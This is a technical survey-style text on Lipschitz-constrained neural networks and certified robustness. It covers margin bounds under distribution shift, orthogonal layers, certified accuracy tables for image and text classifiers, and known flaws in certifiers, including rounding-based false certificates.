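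Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary one, a ResNet-56, gives the correct class a margin of 10.2, but a move of about 0.07 in Euclidean distance reduces it to 0. The average slope along that path is 10.2/0.07, or about 146 per unit. The other network is 1-Lipschitz and has a certified distance of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of 0.24 × √2, or 0.34. Its margin is 30 times smaller than the ResNet's, but its certified distance is more than three times as long as the move that reduces the ResNet's margin to 0. At the common test radius of 36/255, or 0.14, the 1-Lipschitz network's answer is certain to hold and the ResNet's is not. This is a single image chosen as an illustration, but it shows that a large margin alone does not guarantee robustness.

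### Constants that hold only nearby

An ordinary network may be steep in some places and nearly flat around most test inputs. *Formal Guarantees* (2017) notes that an ideal robust classifier would be almost constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes. The global constant then reflects only the transitions. Suppose a score on a line equals 1 until a transition zone of width 0.01, where it falls linearly to −1, so its global constant is 200. For an input 0.5 before the zone, the global inequality gives a distance to failure of at least 1/200 = 0.005, about a hundredth of the true distance.

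A local constant L_r is the largest slope of the score within distance r of one input x. It gives

d_F(x) ≥ min(r, g(x)/L_r).

Inside the ball of radius r, the score falls by at most L_r per unit of distance. Outside the ball, nothing limits how fast it falls, so the guaranteed distance cannot exceed r. In the example with r = 0.4, the score is flat throughout the ball, so the guaranteed distance is 0.4.

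*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) proves a guarantee of this kind that requires only a Lipschitz condition, so it also covers ReLU networks, whose slopes can change abruptly. It then estimates the local Lipschitz constant from slopes at sampled points, using extreme value theory, the statistics of largest values. Sampling can miss the steepest point, so the resulting distance is an estimate and is not guaranteed.

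Local constants work well for the standard robustness test, in which no input moves further than a fixed radius r. They work less well for a W1 ball because a few inputs may move much further. With w in place of γ/L, the margin bound is the share of test inputs with a guaranteed distance below w, plus δ/w. If w exceeds r, every input counts towards that share and the bound is trivial, so a useful bound is at least δ/r. For r = 36/255 and δ = 0.001 this is 0.7%, even if every test input provably keeps its correct class throughout the ball of radius r around it. With a global constant of 1 and a margin of at least 0.5 on every input, the bound would be 0.2%.

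The estimate of L that best predicts how networks perform on new data may not give a valid bound. Chuang and colleagues divided margins by an estimated Lipschitz constant and by the W1 between samples, then scored how well the result predicted which trained networks do well on new data. For one group of CIFAR-10 networks, using features from the eighth layer, the score was 30.4 when they estimated L by the steepest slope at the training examples and 1.1 when they used the product of the layers' constants. The product is a valid upper bound on L, though often a very loose one. The steepest slope at the examples can underestimate L but not overestimate it, and Chuang and colleagues leave the resulting error in their bound to future work.

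### A score that stands in for the real failure

The margin bound limits the probability that g falls to 0 or below. Whether that event is a real failure depends on where g comes from. A company that runs a chatbot cannot write down a formula for catastrophic advice, so it may train a second model, a judge, to rate each answer, and count an answer as catastrophic if its rating is at or below a threshold. The bound then limits the probability that the judge rates an answer as catastrophic, and neither of its terms accounts for catastrophes that the judge rates as safe.

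A small Lipschitz constant can make such a blind spot wider. If L = 1 and the judge gives an input a margin of 2, every input within a distance of 2 has a positive score, and the judge misses any real catastrophe among them. Suppose a tenth of the test inputs lie 0.01 away from missed catastrophes. An average shift of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 can move them all onto those catastrophes. The real failure rate then rises to at least 10%, while the margin bound in the worked example still gives 0.5%.

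The usual reply is to bound the judge's error as well. Suppose a true harm score g* exists, with real failure where g* ≤ 0, and that it has Lipschitz constant K. *Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine* (2025) shows that a learned predictor's average error stays finite under a shift if both the predictor and the true function are Lipschitz. The argument resembles the one that Shen, Qu and colleagues used for domain adaptation. Let ε be the judge's average error under P, the average of |g − g*|. If a test input scores at least γ and its shifted version is a real failure, then the judge's error at the test input plus K times the distance moved must be at least γ. Averaging over the transport plan gives

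Q(real failure) ≤ P(g < γ) + (ε + Kδ)/γ.

With γ = 0.5, K = 1, δ = 0.001 and an average error of 0.05, the bound is 0.3% + 10.2% = 10.5%. Of the 10.2%, the judge's error contributes 10 points and the shift 0.2. The average error would have to be at most 0.001 to contribute no more than the shift.

A limit on the judge's largest error is worth far more than a limit on its average error. If the error is at most ρ on every input that can occur, every real failure has a score of at most ρ, and the margin bound for the score g − ρ gives

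Q(real failure) ≤ Q(g ≤ ρ) ≤ P(g < ρ + γ) + Lδ/γ.

In the worked example, ρ = 0.5 and γ = 0.5 give a bound of 0.8% + 0.2% = 1.0%. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a related bound by Dhouib and colleagues, who shift the ramp the same way to bound the share of new inputs with a small margin.

Both replies rest on facts that are hard to establish for a learned judge. Estimating the average error ε requires people to rate test answers on the true scale. The constant K describes harm itself, and it may be enormous because one changed digit in a drug dose can turn a safe answer into a lethal one. The bound ρ on the largest error must hold even on inputs nobody has tested, because the opponent can move probability to them.

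The judge's error is easier to bound when the score is a physical quantity. If g is the distance to the nearest obstacle, the judge's error is the sensor's error, and the manufacturer may be able to guarantee a maximum. The allowance ρ can also cover doubt about a threshold. The pedestrian detector's score is 0 at a visibility of 50 metres, where the warning is 3 seconds late. An engineer who suspects that harm begins at a delay of 2.8 seconds, which occurs at 60 metres (0.02 × 140 = 2.8), can set ρ = 1, the score at that visibility.

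For a learned judge, the company can also have people check a random sample of answers from deployment. If they check 3,000 answers and find no catastrophe that the judge missed, the rate of missed catastrophes is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This bound comes from samples of Q itself, so it doesn't depend on K or ρ, but it applies only to the audit period.

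## Networks built with a known Lipschitz constant

The margin bound needs a proved Lipschitz constant for the score, and it is informative only if that constant is small compared with the margins. An ordinary trained network rarely meets either condition. Researchers have therefore built networks whose constant is 1 by design and trained them to have large margins.

### Why ordinary networks give useless constants

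A typical neural network layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a constant vector and applies an activation function such as ReLU. The spectral norm of W is the largest factor by which W can multiply the distance between two inputs. It is a valid Lipschitz constant for the layer, because adding the same vector to two points doesn't change the distance between them and ReLU never increases it. If one layer multiplies distances by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together multiply them by at most 6. The product of all the spectral norms is therefore a valid Lipschitz constant for the network.

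In real networks, this product is usually far larger than the true Lipschitz constant, because the direction that one layer stretches most is seldom the one that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one matrix doubles the first coordinate of its input and halves the second, and the next matrix does the reverse. Each has spectral norm 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs, the product is about a million and the true constant is still 1.

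ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, note that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks. A semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem over matrices, gives a tighter upper bound than the product. However, its cost grows with the cube of the number of activations, so a network twice as large takes about eight times as long.

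Ordinary networks are steep, so even a better estimate of their Lipschitz constants would be large. The ResNet-56 in the previous section lost a margin of 10.2 within a distance of 0.07, so no valid constant for its margin can be below 146. Training has to aim for a small constant. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) compared two small CIFAR-10 networks that both classified about 45% of images correctly. The Lipschitz bound was 7,619 after ordinary training and 15.2 after training with a cap on the stretching factors. The capped network kept more of its accuracy under attack.

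### A layer that cannot stretch

A square matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ = I, where Qᵀ is Q with rows and columns swapped and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by Q rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, so a layer with such a matrix has Lipschitz constant 1. Gradient descent changes each entry of a matrix separately, which would soon destroy this property. The Cayley map avoids the problem by computing Q from a matrix θ whose entries can take any value:

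1. Let θ have rows (3, 0.7) and (0.2, −1).
2. Subtract the transpose to get A = θ − θᵀ, with rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0). The diagonal always cancels, and mirrored entries have opposite signs.
3. Compute Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. Here I − A has rows (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1), and the inverse of I + A is 0.8 times the same matrix.
4. The product has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by 53 degrees.

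A move of (3, 4) becomes (−1.4, 4.8), and both have length 5. The method works for any θ because Aᵀ = −A, so Qᵀ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A) and the factors of QᵀQ cancel. The exponential map uses the same A but computes Q = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + ⋯, which in the example rotates by 0.5 radians, or 29 degrees, in the other direction.

A stack of 30 such layers with ReLU between them has Lipschitz constant at most 1, because the constants multiply and each is at most 1. An input with margin M therefore keeps its class until it has moved at least M/√2, by the result on class scores in the previous section.

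Dividing a matrix by its spectral norm also gives a constant of 1, but the resulting matrix shrinks every direction except the one the original stretched most. The matrix that doubles one coordinate and halves the other would then leave the first unchanged and quarter the second. After ten such layers, the network would hardly respond to the second coordinate, and any margin that depended on it would be tiny.

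Image classifiers mostly use convolutions, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position in the picture. If the convolution wraps around at the edges, a Fourier transform splits it into a separate matrix for each frequency, and the Cayley map can make each of these orthogonal. Every layer must then compute a transform and its inverse. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) proves that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if exactly one of its weights is nonzero and that weight is 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the picture and possibly reverses its sign. The LipNeXt network therefore has no convolutions. Each block mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of them by one position up, down, left or right, and mixes them back.

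### Keeping matrices orthogonal during training

One family of methods adds a penalty to the training loss. Moustapha Cisse and colleagues introduced one such method, Parseval networks, in 2017. It penalises the squared entries of WᵀW − I, which are all zero exactly when W is orthogonal. Brau and colleagues point out that a gradient step of the right size on this penalty is one step of a classical orthogonalisation algorithm. It turns each stretching factor s into s(1.5 − 0.5s²), so a factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 in four steps. But every training step on the classification loss moves W away from orthogonality again, and there is time for only a few correction steps. If each of 30 layers ends up with a factor of 1.05, the product is 4.3. The engineer must measure these factors after training to have any guarantee.

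Reparameterised weights, as in the Cayley example, satisfy the constraint exactly at every training step. Most published methods work this way and differ mainly in the map they use. Each training step computes the map and its derivative for every layer. After training, the engineer can usually store the resulting matrices, so the network runs as fast as an ordinary one.

Optimisation on the set of orthogonal matrices changes the update rule instead. W starts orthogonal, and each update multiplies it by a small rotation, the exponential of a matrix A derived from the gradient. The product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so W stays orthogonal. Hu and colleagues reduced the computation by truncating the exponential series after a few terms, which works because A is small when the learning rate is low.

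In the 2×2 case, computing a rotation by 0.035 radians only up to the A² term stretches every vector by about two parts in ten million. After 100,000 such updates the stretch would be 2%, and over 32 layers it would compound to a factor of about 1.9. Hu and colleagues therefore reset each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

### Restoring expressive power

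A stack of orthogonal matrices and ReLUs has Lipschitz constant 1, but it cannot represent every function with that constant, such as |x|. A ReLU construction of |x| maps x to the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), applies ReLU, and adds the two results with weights 1/√2 each. Both weight vectors have length 1, but the output is only |x|/2 because ReLU sets one member of the pair to zero. Each such fold halves the slope and therefore the margin.

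Sorting the pair so that the larger number comes first fixes this. The pair becomes (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and the last layer subtracts the second number from the first, with weights 1/√2, to give exactly |x|. Sorting only reorders the numbers, so it discards nothing. Cem Anil, James Lucas and Roger Grosse named the general version GroupSort and proved that suitably constrained networks with it can approximate any Lipschitz function. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof is for weights bounded in a different norm from the Euclidean one that certificates usually use. Hu and colleagues show that sorting pairs is the same as rotating, taking the absolute value of half the coordinates, and rotating back. Their own activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

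Residual layers, which add a correction to their input, offer another way. One such layer computes

x − (2/‖θ‖²) × θᵀ ReLU(θx + b),

and has constant 1 for any θ and b. In one dimension with θ = 1 and b = 0, this is x − 2 × ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. The ReLU still discards half of the inputs, but the x outside it preserves them. Davide Murari and colleagues proved that residual ReLU networks with constant 1 can approximate any function with constant 1 on a bounded, closed set. These results cover networks with a single output. For several outputs, as in a classifier with ten classes, Brau and colleagues describe the question as open.

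### Losses that enlarge margins

A network with constant 1 can still have margins close to zero, and then its certificates are valid but cover radii too small to be useful. Ordinary cross-entropy does little to prevent this, because increasing the margin of an already safe input still lowers the loss, which draws training away from inputs near the boundary. Losses designed for these networks use a target radius r, which corresponds to a margin of √2 × r.

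- The hinge loss max(0, √2 × r − M) is positive until the margin M reaches the target and zero after that.
- A modified cross-entropy subtracts an offset, typically √2 × r, from the correct logit and divides all logits by a temperature. A higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii and lowers ordinary accuracy.
- *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) adds an extra class, meaning "not certified", whose logit is the highest wrong logit plus √2 × r. Ordinary cross-entropy on the enlarged list then penalises inputs whose correct answer the network cannot certify.
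- The annealing loss of BRONet, a network that Bo-Han Lai and colleagues published in 2025, reduces the weight of inputs whose margin already exceeds the target, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the others.

### Certified accuracy on images

The usual measure is certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly with a proof that no change up to a given size alters the answer. Hu and colleagues compared LipNeXt with BRONet. Figures below are percentages, and the radii are Euclidean distances. For rows marked "generated", the training data included additional images from a diffusion model.

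| Data set and training images | Network | Parameters | Accuracy without changes | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10, generated | BRONet | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10, generated | LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 |
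| CIFAR-100, generated | BRONet | 68 million | 61.6 | 49.1 | 27.2 |
| CIFAR-100, generated | LipNeXt | 512 million | 63.6 | 55.2 | 28.3 |

At equal size and with the same data, LipNeXt leads by only 0.6 points at 36/255 on CIFAR-10. Its main advantage is that it scales to larger sizes. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained networks with one and two billion parameters, using a separate network for each target radius.

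| Target radius | Network | Parameters | Accuracy without changes | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | BRONet, generated images | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| 1 | LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| 1 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0 | 22.4 |

The comparison includes no BRONet result at radius 1. At radius 36/255 on ImageNet, LipNeXt is about 23 times as large as BRONet, but BRONet had more training data because LipNeXt was trained without generated images. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised the certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding depth stopped helping between 64 and 128 layers.

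Certificates of this kind need only one run of the network, whereas randomised smoothing needs thousands. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies them to networks that label every pixel of an image. In a network with constant 1, a change of size r to the image changes the pixel outputs, taken together, by at most r, so an attacker has one budget to divide among the pixels. The worst attack flips the pixels with the smallest margins first, by the same knapsack argument as for distributions. On street scenes of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the certificate took less than 0.1 seconds, about 600 times faster than randomised smoothing with comparable certificates.

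### What these accuracies guarantee under a shift

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs whose answer is correct and whose certified distance to failure is at least r. The margin bound therefore becomes

error rate under Q ≤ 1 − (certified accuracy at r) + δ/r.

With r = 36/255 and an average shift of δ = 0.001, LipNeXt's error rate on CIFAR-10 is at most 18.3% + 0.7% = 19.0%. On ImageNet the bound is 58.8% + 0.7% = 59.5%. For δ = 0.01 the two bounds rise to 25.4% and 65.9%.

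These figures are meaningful guarantees on an error rate. They hold for every distribution within the radius, whereas an ordinary network with a constant in the thousands would give a vacuous bound at δ = 0.01. Most of the 19.0% is unrelated to the shift, because the network misclassifies 7.3% of the unchanged images and another 11 points come from images it classifies correctly but with too short a certified distance. If those distances were spread evenly between 0 and 36/255, the ramp version of the bound would be 13.5%.

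The bound is useful only for small shifts. Changing one colour value by one step moves an image by 1/255, or about 0.004, so δ = 0.001 allows such a change in only one image out of four. Brightening every colour value by 0.01 moves a CIFAR image by 0.55, and at δ = 0.55 the bound exceeds 1 at every radius in the table. A new camera would change the images more than this brightening does.

The figures are far too weak to guarantee against catastrophic failure. For a target of one in a million, an uncertified share of 18.3% is 183,000 times too large. A narrower definition of failure, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit, might make that share much smaller, because only one pair of logits would matter. But the δ/r term would remain. Even if every test image had a certified distance of 1, the average shift would have to be below 0.000001 to meet the target, and the δ/D floor would apply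 to any better network.

### Language models

Current language models use dot-product attention, which has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs. Attention updates each token's vector with a weighted average of the tokens' vectors, and the weights depend on products between vectors. Suppose three tokens have the single numbers 0, R and −R as their vectors. In the first token's average, each token's weight is proportional to e raised to the product of its number and the first token's number. The first number is 0, so the weights are equal and the average is 0. If the first number rises to a small s, the average rises by about s × (1 + 2R²)/3. That is a slope of 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100, and the slope grows without limit as R increases. The growth rates for transformers that Le and colleagues use hold only where the inputs to attention stay within a bounded range.

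Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with an enforced bound. They made four main changes:

- After every training step, they capped the stretching factors of the weight matrices.
- They divided the attention scores by the dimension d of the vectors instead of by √d, which gives attention a constant of 1 as long as its inputs have size at most 1.
- They replaced the usual residual connection, x + block(x), with a weighted average of x and block(x). The usual form can double the constant at each step, so 24 of them could multiply it by 17 million.
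- They removed layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector and can amplify small differences without limit.

They then trained models with 145 million parameters on internet text and measured how often each predicted the next token correctly.

| Cap on stretching factors | Proved Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary baseline) | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
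| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10^110 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10^264 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

With a Lipschitz bound of 10^264 and a margin of 10, the shift term of the margin bound exceeds 1 unless δ is below 10^−263. The true constant is probably much smaller. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, so the model seems to operate far from the worst case. But a guarantee must rely on a proven constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

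For text, the choice of distance also matters, because a bound on vectors covers small changes to a token's vector, while a user changes whole characters or words. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) worked out Lipschitz constants of convolutional text classifiers for the edit distance. They trained classifiers with constant 1, so that a single run certifies a number of edits that cannot change the prediction. On AG-News, a collection of news articles in four topics, the verified accuracy was 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two. The method was four orders of magnitude faster than earlier ones.

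These certificates do not always improve a guarantee under shift. Under edit distance, any text classifier satisfies Q(F) ≤ P(F) + δ, where δ is the average shift in edits per text. If a classifier gets 30% of unchanged texts wrong and δ is 0.1, this bound is 40%. A ramp that counts each text within one edit of failure as half a failure adds 15.6 percentage points but halves the shift term, so its bound is 30% + 15.6% + 0.1/2 = 50.6%, which is worse. In this example, the certificates help only when δ exceeds about 0.3. At δ = 0.5, they lower the bound from 80% to 71%.

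### Certificates that are false

Everything so far assumes that the Lipschitz constant and the margins are correct. The usual way to compute a spectral norm, the power method, approaches the true value from below. For example, the matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has norm 2. Starting from (1, 1), the method gives 1.58, then 1.96, then 1.997. Starting from (0, 1), it stays at 1. Stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a certified distance that is too long. An underestimate of 1% in each of 32 layers lengthens every certified distance by 38%.

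Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the norm. At each stage it takes the square root of the sum of squared entries, which is never less than the norm, then takes further square roots to undo the squaring. For the same matrix it gives 2.236, then 2.031, then 2.001, all of which are safe to use as upper bounds.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found worse problems in the certifier published with *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. One was a bug in how it computed norms for layers with small weights. They trained an ordinary network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, then repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which changes neither the network's outputs nor its true constant. The certifier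 nevertheless computed a tiny constant and reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and certified at radius 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found successful attacks within that radius on 8,682 of the certified images.

A second bug made the certifier approve, at any radius, any input whose logits were all equal, although such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary. The third flaw was that rounding turned the Lipschitz constants of networks with very small weights into 0.

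Tobler and colleagues then wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks proofs about the code. The certifier uses Gram iteration and exact fractions. On small dense networks, 95.40% of MNIST images were both correctly classified and certified at radius 0.3, as were 35.95% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.141. Both figures are within 0.22 percentage points of the unverified certifier's results for the same networks, so the correct computation barely reduced certified accuracy when nobody had tampered with the weights.

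The verified certifier still assumes that the network computes with exact numbers. Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that a network running on real hardware is not a Lipschitz function. Rounding can make its outputs for two inputs differ by a fixed amount however close the inputs are, just as the failure indicator can jump by 1.

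For normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about 0.000002 or less, and none for ordinary test images at the standard radii. An attacker who controls the weights can do much more damage. Murray added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause large rounding errors. The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the verified certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within the radius that the network classified differently. After the same change to the CIFAR-10 network, Murray refuted 370 certificates.

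Murray's remedy keeps the exact-arithmetic constant and adds a proved limit on the total rounding error. This limit serves as ρ, the judge's largest error in the previous section, in the margin bound, and an input's margin must exceed it to count. The share of images both classified correctly and certified fell from 95.40% to 95.17% on MNIST and from 35.95% to 16.96% on CIFAR-10. Measuring the rounding error on each test image with a 64-bit run of the network raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%. With 16-bit arithmetic, the method could not certify any images.

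This affects the best results in the tables above. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in a 16-bit format, which is one reason it can be so large. Murray's theory covers only dense networks, so there is no proven bound on the rounding errors of a two-billion-parameter LipNeXt. LipNeXt's certified accuracies hold for the network in exact arithmetic, and an engineer who wants to rely on them has to control the weights and run the network at higher precision.

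### Is the loss of accuracy inherent?

The two LipNeXt networks in the ImageNet table classified 41% and 57% of unchanged images correctly, while the attack-trained Swin-L network in the earlier experiments classified 78.6% correctly. Researchers disagree about whether a small Lipschitz constant necessarily reduces accuracy.

Massena and colleagues hold that Lipschitz networks can approximate as much as unconstrained ones for every task except regression, where the output's scale matters. The simplest reason, which Newhouse and colleagues take from work by Louis Béthune and others, is that dividing all the logits by L turns any classifier with constant L into one with constant 1 without changing its answers. Dividing the logits of the transformer with the bound of 10^264 by 10^263 would give it a bound of 10 and leave its accuracy at 39.5%, nearly twice that of the model in the table with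 the same bound. Its margins would shrink by the same factor, so its certified distances would be as useless as before. The constant alone therefore doesn't limit accuracy, and any conflict must be between accuracy and certified distance.

Such a conflict is unavoidable only if inputs of different classes lie close together. Suppose every input of class A is at least 2r from every input of class B, and let

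g(x) = half of (the distance from x to class B − the distance from x to class A).

This function has Lipschitz constant 1 and is at least r on A and at most −r on B, so it classifies every input correctly and certifies each one at radius r. For r = 36/255, the classes need to be only 0.28 apart. Two small photographs whose colour values typically differ by 0.25 are 13.9 apart, so most pairs of images are much farther apart than necessary.

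Finding such a function from a limited number of examples is harder. Brau and colleagues cite Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert's measurement that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 points of certified accuracy. Generated images alone raised BRONet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.6% to 78.3%. This suggests that much of the present gap comes from too little data and networks that are too small.

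There are also signs of a real trade-off. LipNeXt loses 16 points of ordinary accuracy on ImageNet when its target radius rises from 36/255 to 1, with the same architecture and size. A scaling law by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, fitted to networks that resist known attacks but have no certificates, levels off at about 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best network so far reaches 74%, and according to the law, closing the gap would take about a billion times the computation used to train that network. That 90% limit may be due more to ambiguous images than to the constraint, since some altered images no longer clearly belong to their original class.

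For text, some loss of certification is unavoidable whenever one edit changes the right answer. Deleting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so a classifier that gets both versions right cannot be certified against a single edit on either. The same is true of the drug dose in the previous section, where the safe answer and the lethal one differ by one digit, and more data or computation cannot increase that distance. News topics rarely depend on a single edit, so the 38.80% on AG-News probably reflects the limits of the method.
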